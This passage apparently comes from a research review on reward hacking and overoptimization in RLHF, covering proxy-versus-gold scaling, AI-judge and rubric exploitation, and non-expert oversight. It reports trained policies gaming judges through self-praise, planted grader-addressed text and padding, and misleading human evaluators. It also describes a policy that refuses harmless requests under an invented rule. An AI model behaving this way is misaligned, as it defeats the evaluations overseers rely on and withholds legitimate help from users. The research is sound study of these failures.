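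Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in *d*, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula did. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either exact formula.

In some training runs, the gold score levels off instead of declining. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters and averaged the scores of two gold models with 8 billion parameters each. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score plateaued. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, but the gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

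Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which limited how far the policy could drift from its starting point. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in their main runs, which may be why their gold scores fell further. When they added one, the gold score at any distance from the starting policy stayed the same, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

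### Better proxies and more data

Larger proxies delayed the decline in Gao's experiments. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes, while β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. A small change in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. If β in the example above falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400 and the highest gold score doubles.

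Later work with much larger models gives similar results, with some exceptions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes for training the same policy. The policy raised its scores by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but response lengths were much more stable with 72 billion. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one gave better results on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese. One suggested reason is that a large reward model also learns the noise in human preference data. Gao's proxies could not have had this problem, because their labels contained no noise.

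More data also helped. Gao's proxies did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily beyond that. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the highest gold score a developer can reach grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They assume that each possible response has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution. M comparisons can include at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the developer can do no better than pick the best response in the comparisons. The expected maximum of many normal draws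 grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

The same argument sets a limit on optimization. The gold score can exceed its starting value by at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the developer wastes information that the comparisons contain. If it is much larger, the additional optimization cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

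Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted well, but for the smallest proxy they could not distinguish it statistically from one based on log M without the square root. If the square-root law held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they have not shown that the law holds when training changes the policy.

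Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and fit a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Splitting the training into *k* rounds thus adds β*d* log *k*. Each extra round adds less than the one before, and going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried training in rounds in an experiment with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

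Accuracy on a fixed test set turned out to be a poor predictor of how well a proxy withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues had suspected that reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared language models that judge which of two stories is better. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter judge was the gold evaluator.

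At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the lower ratings.

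### Errors that several proxies share

Coste and colleagues avoided much of the decline without a larger proxy. They fitted five reward models to the same comparisons and gave each response the lowest of the five scores, so that a response had to score well with all of them. This eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n sampling, and also with PPO when they added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization with PPO, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

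The five models differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order of their training data, so the errors that the ensemble removed must have come largely from chance differences in training. Such errors are not evidence of approval-seeking, because they have nothing to do with what any reviewer likes. At least in these experiments, much of the decline came from policies or samples that scored well because of one network's random errors.

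Taking the lowest score in an ensemble cannot correct a mistake that every member makes. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two proxies built on different families of language models. The policy's responses grew to an average of 728 tokens (word fragments). Two AI judges from outside the experiment preferred them to the starting policy's responses 61% of the time, compared with 67% after training against a single proxy.

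### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

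Rafailov and colleagues found a clear effect of policy size. Their policy with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. The smaller models also relied more on length. The effect of size may not contradict Gao's result, because under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies are harder to exploit.

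Evidence from other kinds of training is also mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak AI verifier, which checked responses against a list of criteria. The larger policies scored higher with a panel of reference judges, but the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier newly credited, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three policies. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one.

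More capable policies get better at both answering honestly and exploiting their evaluators, and the gap between proxy and gold scores depends on which improves faster. These results don't support a general rule that more capable policies exploit their evaluators more.

### What the policies learned

Wang and colleagues trained the same policies against two proxies to find which responses were scored too highly, since a pair of curves does not show this. One proxy was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, two families of open language models. Both proxies had learned from the same comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out ones.

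Policies trained against the two proxies learned opposite behaviors. Wang and colleagues asked them about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%. They learned to deflect instead, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. When they deflected, they usually explained how to look up the answer.

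The scores explain the difference. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, at least in the starting policies' responses. The Llama proxy did not do this in responses from the Qwen policy, and after training it scored deflection higher.

Reinforcement learning would produce the same result even if no policy had worked out what its evaluator rewards. A policy that sometimes deflected a question and received a high score would become more likely to deflect the next one, without any representation of the proxy. When Wang and colleagues had an AI judge describe 228 pairs of responses with similar gold scores but very different proxy scores, self-praise was rare and no response contained text addressed to a grader. This is only weak evidence against approval-seeking, since a model could seek approval without mentioning the grader.

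The results for sycophancy are more informative. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, but the gold models scored sycophantic responses much lower. Training left the policies' tendency to adopt these wrong answers almost unchanged. A policy that relied on a general idea of what reviewers like to hear might have begun to agree with users more often. These policies changed mainly where the scores favored a change, as expected if training reinforces habits directly.

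Wang and colleagues audited a response whenever one proxy's score for it exceeded another's by more than a fixed threshold, and penalized it if the gold score did not support the higher proxy score. During training, slightly more responses than expected had score gaps just below the threshold. The excess was 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it may be due to chance. Even a real excess could arise without the model knowing the rule, because training makes the penalized responses less likely without penalizing those just below the threshold.

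### Why these policies could hardly model their evaluator

Gao's gold score is the truth by definition, so in the notation of the previous section, the shared error S and the held-out evaluator's own error H are both zero. The gap therefore equals the change in T, the proxy's own error, which consists entirely of failures to copy the gold model. The gold model learned from people and may have picked up some of their mistakes, but those mistakes count as correct in the experiment.

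Because a gold reward model supplies the labels, these experiments contain no human error. This removes the main incentive for approval-seeking in Cotra's argument, which is to tell raters what they wrongly believe. Gao's proxy models learned from labels that were correct by the experiment's own standard. Coste and colleagues randomly flipped some labels, but this does not restore the incentive, because random flips favor no particular kind of response. A hurried reader's mistakes would create that incentive, because they consistently favor confident answers with impressive quotations.

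The policies also had little information from which to build a model of the evaluator. Their prompts were ordinary instructions that did not describe it, and the training algorithm used their scores only to adjust the weights, so the scores never appeared in their input. A language model's training text includes a great deal about what human readers like, but nothing about the quirks of a particular 12-million-parameter proxy. The policy would have had to infer those quirks from the weight adjustments alone, and it could earn the same reward by learning to produce the responses that scored well. Raychev and colleagues also turned off their policies' reasoning mode, which removed the most obvious place for a policy to reason about the evaluator.

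Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies, so they did not intend a decline in gold scores as evidence that a model had an aim. The shape of the curve isn't such evidence either, because the same rise and fall can occur without a neural network. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) produces it from a small set of possible outputs, a table of true rewards and a flawed proxy. As probability shifts step by step toward the outputs with the highest proxy scores, some of which are rare and bad, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

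### What a more capable policy would change

A more capable policy could overcome some of these obstacles. It might recognize from a prompt that it is in training, guess what kind of grader will score the response, and reason about that grader's weaknesses before answering. It could then exploit an error it had never been rewarded for exploiting, whereas a policy acting from habit could do so only if the new case resembled an old one. Gao and colleagues suggest that their curves could then change abruptly.

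*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence that exploitation has a threshold. It tests whether models on coding tasks can predict what a flawed evaluator will accept. Visible exploitation appeared only in models with a measurable ability to do this, and both emerged above a certain scale in more than one model family. This does not establish that modeling the evaluator caused the exploitation, since larger models acquire many abilities at once. An abrupt change in the gold score would also be ambiguous, because a policy can find a rewarded habit by chance and adopt it quickly.

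Using more capable models would not introduce human error into labels that come from a gold model. To test whether a policy learns to exploit people's misjudgments, an experimenter needs labels from people, or from a model that makes the same systematic mistakes, along with a gold evaluator that does not make those mistakes.

Even a perfect gold model's scores would not reveal a policy's motive. The policy that does best under the penalized reward depends only on the starting policy, the proxy's scores and the strength of the penalty. If an approval-seeking policy and one with only habits both reached that optimum, they would behave identically and get the same gold scores.

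## Reinforcement learning against AI judges, checked by a hidden judge or answer key

In the synthetic experiments, a gold model supplied the labels the proxy learned from. Developers can also skip this step and have an ordinary language model grade each response during training. They do so mainly for tasks where no rule can check the answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a story. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with the correct number.

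The AI judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for asking about other symptoms. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of available points the response earns. A response that meets only the first criterion gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

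AI judges wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, with the majority vote of three frontier models from different companies. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Wrong rejections withhold reward from good responses, while wrong acceptances reward bad responses and so train the model to produce more like them.

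### Adding a second judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Claude Sonnet, the better judge, costs about 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for occasional checks but not for every response in training.

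On medical questions, both judges' scores for the largest policy rose until about step 240. The Claude score then peaked at 31% and fell to about 28%, while the GPT-4o-mini score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the Claude score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not have caused this, because it would shift a whole curve without changing its shape. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change with the policy's responses could produce a false decline. They therefore also examined the responses and found that the policy had collapsed into similar, template-like answers.

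Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at every training step. Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. With random removal, no shortcut earned reward at every step. The largest policy's average Claude score on science questions late in training was 57%, compared with 50% without removal, though it still fell well below its peak. This fits the idea that steady reward builds habits, but they have not established the mechanism.

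The quality of the training judge matters more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. It stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate judge.

### A judge with a known bias

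With ordinary judges, researchers have to work out after the fact which errors a policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding an error of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other checks only whether the response has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. The policy's reward is

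training reward = clean score + 0.5 × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The clean score alone is the held-out score.

The average difference between the two scores is therefore exactly 0.5 times the share of responses that have the feature. If 30% of the responses praise themselves, the difference is 0.15, and it can never exceed 0.5. Any mistake by the clean judge enters both scores and cancels, so the difference can't be due to the judge's mistakes or to the model's lack of ability. For the same reason, the difference doesn't measure the biases of the clean judge, which is "clean" only in the sense that the experimenters added nothing to it.

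The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts. One tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other consists of health questions. On each set, they tried a bonus for each of four features: certain words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the training reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. The exceptions were tone on the instruction prompts and format on the health questions. The researchers suspect that the model produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus.

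Wang and colleagues defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which the score difference and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

To explain this range, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and asked whether the feature was more common in good responses or in bad ones. They used an odds ratio:

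odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successful responses) / (odds of the feature among unsuccessful responses).

Suppose 10% of successful responses and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 1 to 9 for successful responses and 1 to 4 for unsuccessful ones, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is unrelated to success.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset, in steps |
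|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of prompts, exploitation started later when the odds ratio was lower. A low ratio means that the feature tends to occur in responses with poor clean scores. The clean score then discourages the feature while the bonus encourages it, so exploitation takes longer to start. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the weight of the bonus to 0.3 or 1.

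Self-praise came last in both sets. It is an obvious tactic for a model working out how to impress a judge, and the policy produced it 95% of the time when asked, yet it took more than 450 steps to adopt it. This delay is expected if the policy learns only from its scores, but it would also fit a policy that had thought about its judge and wrongly guessed that boasting would count against it.

Wang and colleagues also gave an AI monitor samples of the policy's reasoning and answers, but it missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that could compare early responses with late ones found all six. The monitor may have missed revealing passages because it saw only three examples from each of 16 steps, but the exploitation was still easier to see as a trend than in any single response.

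### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Real judges have many flaws, and a policy may exploit only one or two of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the reward. A hidden rule-based program also checked the answers, so the researchers knew when the judge had accepted a wrong one.

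They studied 14 kinds of worthless response that some judges accept, including stray symbols, an opening phrase with no work after it, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together, and then by the 256 responses in a training step, to get what they call exposure, the expected number of rewards for that kind of response in the first step.

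For example, suppose one flaw occurs in 4% of the policy's responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3, or about 3.1. A second flaw that occurs in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The first flaw should win, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept the second.

The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in 2. When a flaw had twice the exposure, the policy exploited it in roughly half as many steps. Each flaw that the policy exploited first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by that point.

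Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws because the untouched policy hardly ever produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with flawed responses. Each kind of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and all the kinds together made up about a quarter. They rotated these shares across starting policies so that a flaw that was rare in one was common in another. In three control runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

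A quarter is far more than any developer would include by accident, so the researchers ran a second test with two planted flaws that made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one flaw would win and either the acceptance rate or the starting rate predicted the other would. Exposure predicted the winner in all six runs, but in only three of four after they blocked one flaw by rule.

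Exposure also predicts only which flaw spreads first. Once most of the policy's responses contain that flaw, another flaw that the judge accepts more often can earn above-average rewards and replace it, provided the policy still produces the second flaw.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untouched policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains why. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, here eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

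√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*),

and the size of the advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the response. If a worthless response is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, the advantage is about 0.35. On easy problems most of the group is right anyway, so fooling the judge gains little.

### What reinforcement alone can explain

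These experiments support a simple account of how a gap opens between the training judge's scores and the hidden evaluator's. A policy happens to produce some pattern, the judge rewards it, and training makes it more common. Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw would appear first from two rates that do not depend on what the policy believes about its judge, so the explanation does not require the policy to be seeking approval.

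A policy that knew its judge's weaknesses could have gone straight to the flaw the judge accepts most often, but in half of the 12 runs the policy exploited a different flaw first. This is evidence against the idea that the policy knowingly manipulated its judge. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the policy wanted approval but knew nothing about its judge, since such a policy would have to use trial and error and could look the same.

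Text addressed to a grader is weaker evidence of approval-seeking than it looks. Several of the planted flaws were instructions to the judge or statements written to look like its verdict. The experimenters had put these strings in the policy's training data, and the rewards made them more frequent. Someone who saw only the trained policy's responses might well conclude that the policy had set out to manipulate the judge.

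The account doesn't explain the starting rate of each flaw. In these runs the rate came from the planted examples, but a more capable model might first produce a flaw because it had reasoned about what a judge would accept. The exposure formula would count those responses the same way. A gap can therefore appear without the model seeking approval, at least in a small model, but this doesn't rule out approval-seeking in a larger one.

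### An oracle judge for questions about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a hidden judge to study models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Simple rules determined the rewards. The hidden judge, which the researchers call an oracle, was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model.

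The simplest rule scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. The smallest policy, with 2 billion parameters, learned to refuse too often, and the oracle classified 42.6% of its responses as reward hacking (exploiting the reward). The figure was 18.3% for the largest policy, which had 32 billion parameters. A second rule, which also compared keywords in the response with a reference answer, cut these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%.

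A third rule gave credit for mentioning objects in the image, again checked by keyword. This made the results slightly worse at all four model sizes, because a policy could name objects without using them in its answer. On questions about charts, an AI judge checked the visual evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that judge was the oracle model, so the oracle was no longer held out.

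In several settings, responses that earned a higher reward than the model's earlier ones showed hacking more often than responses overall. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning was creating new failures. This comparison can't establish that, because selecting for high reward also selects for the reward's mistakes, as in best-of-n sampling. Better evidence comes from their direct comparison, in which the oracle rated the largest policy's response below the one from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases under the simplest rule.

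A separate stress test gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Among policies with 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was about 67% with one training algorithm and 45.5% with another. The judge's preferences were the same both times, so the size of a gap depends partly on how an algorithm turns rewards into weight updates.

The oracle belongs to the same family of models as the policies, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may inherit its biases.

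### Whether two judges make the same mistakes

A hidden judge can reveal only the errors it does not share with the training judge, so the overlap between their errors matters more than how many errors each one makes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much language models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for accuracy. It reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models did so more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture.

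Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation directly in ten AI judges. It averaged 0.21 between pairs. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ten judges it gives about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

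A different kind of judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of language models and specialized decision models are also correlated. The correlation remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive version.

Researchers first encountered this problem with reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal combined several reward models into ensembles. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately on general text generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But policies still learned to exploit the separately pretrained ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

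The CHERRL policies may be an example of the same thing in a public benchmark. The policy that learned to praise itself on the instruction prompts scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of responses, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus and 10.3 for the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy. They did not test this, and the damage may instead have affected a narrower range of abilities than Arena-Hard tests. Judging the responses again with the self-praise removed would help to decide between these explanations.

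Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report a clearer failure. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained against judges that gave only a score had gold scores that rose and then fell. Policies trained against judges that had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. A researcher who saw only those scores would have called the training a success.

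Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them and added a note approving of the refusal. The gold judge still accepted such responses after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1, their judge for Arena-Hard, also preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

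Training the judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been crucial. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without this imitation, and the gold scores of policies trained against those judges fell as usual. Yet the 4-billion-parameter versions of both kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary responses, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. One explanation is that the judges that imitated the reasoning also learned the gold judge's errors, and the policy then learned to exploit these shared errors.

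### What makes a hidden judge stronger

A larger model with a better benchmark score is not necessarily a stronger judge for this purpose. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a fine-tuned version of it. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor guide to how well a judge resists exploitation, so a hidden judge needs testing on responses from late in training.

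A hidden judge is also more useful if it has information that the training judge lacks. An answer key is the clearest example, since a response cannot raise its score by sounding convincing. Lyu and colleagues' program agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. But when developers have an answer key, they can usually train on it directly and have less need for an AI judge.

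For open-ended tasks, researchers usually have to settle for a hidden judge with a different origin. It should at least come from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, and it should not have supplied the training judge's labels or reasoning. The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* meets the second condition and largely the first, and it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Yet its members share many kinds of error with cheaper judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, in nearly the same proportions.

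The hidden judge should also not depend on the rubric used in training. After medical training with the more accurate judge, the three frontier models compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward including something, and hardly any to criteria that penalize errors or padding, so even a judge that applied each criterion carefully would have missed most of the decline.

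## Non-expert human reviewers checked against experts or answer keys

A hidden AI judge often makes the same mistakes as the AI judge used in training, so some researchers use people as reviewers instead. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get the model to do the task well, and the more skilled group checks the result. For example, people who speak English but little French could train a model to translate between the two languages, and bilingual people could grade the translations.

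In a sandwiching experiment, the experts must stay out of the training completely, and the non-experts may not use anything the experts have written. The experiment is practice for supervising models that know more than any available expert, when nobody will be able to supply the right answers. Here, the experts can show where supervision failed before the failures do any harm.

Researchers can use sandwiching to test whether non-experts who follow a particular supervision method get reliable answers from a model. They can also use it to test what a model learns when its reward depends on non-experts' judgments. Only an experiment that trains the model on such judgments can produce a training gap.

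Any sandwiching experiment assumes that the experts are better judges than the non-experts. An early objection to Cotra's proposal was that this assumption fails for moral questions. If most of the non-experts oppose abortion and most of the experts don't, a model trained on the non-experts' ratings will score badly with the experts, but the gap will reflect a disagreement about values. Most experiments so far avoid this problem by using questions with agreed answers.

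### People questioning a fixed model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of Cotra's proposal. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts.

One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, whose questions require a thorough understanding of a story of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions.

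With the assistant's help, participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without help. These figures exclude one person from each group. Without help, those two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, compared with 57% and 49% for the other participants. They outperformed the model, so it was not sandwiched between them and the answer key. Excluding them fits the design, but it means the reported gains apply only to people who needed the help.

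This experiment tested a method of supervision in which participants could ask the assistant to justify an answer, check its replies for consistency and combine them with their own judgment. The assistant had already gone through preference training, but its weights did not change during the experiment, so there was no change in its behavior to measure. If it defended a wrong answer, it could have done so from ignorance, habit or approval-seeking, and researchers could not tell which from the participants' accuracy. Bowman and colleagues suggest that developers could use the answers from such conversations to update the model. Researchers could then look for a gap between the participants' verdicts and the answer key.

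### Two held-out scores for one model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models and compared three scores for each one, using QuALITY and a set of difficult programming problems called APPS.

| Score | Questions about stories | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A reward model's score for the answer and the argument for it | Whether the program passes the two simplest tests |
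| Human approval | Verdict of a reader with the story and three minutes | Verdict of a programmer with ten minutes |
| Correctness | Whether the answer matches that of three to five readers with no time limit | Whether the program passes every test, 34 on average |

Human approval and correctness were both held out. The evaluators never supplied rewards, so a rise in their approval means whatever raised the training reward also won people's approval. Correctness shows whether the outputs actually improved.

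For the story questions, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose an option and argue for it. They trained it separately against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

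The programming policy also had 7 billion parameters. The researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model for it, so they first watched how people checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

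The evaluators were 35 experienced English readers and 10 students who knew Python well. The researchers had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, then dropped those who did badly in a trial, including some who blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers tested each policy on 250 questions.

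### More approval without more correct answers

After training, people approved more outputs in all three settings, but correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
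| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

These figures also give a rough idea of where the extra approval went. If *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs that people approve, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they approve, then

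approval = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*

error rate = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*f*.

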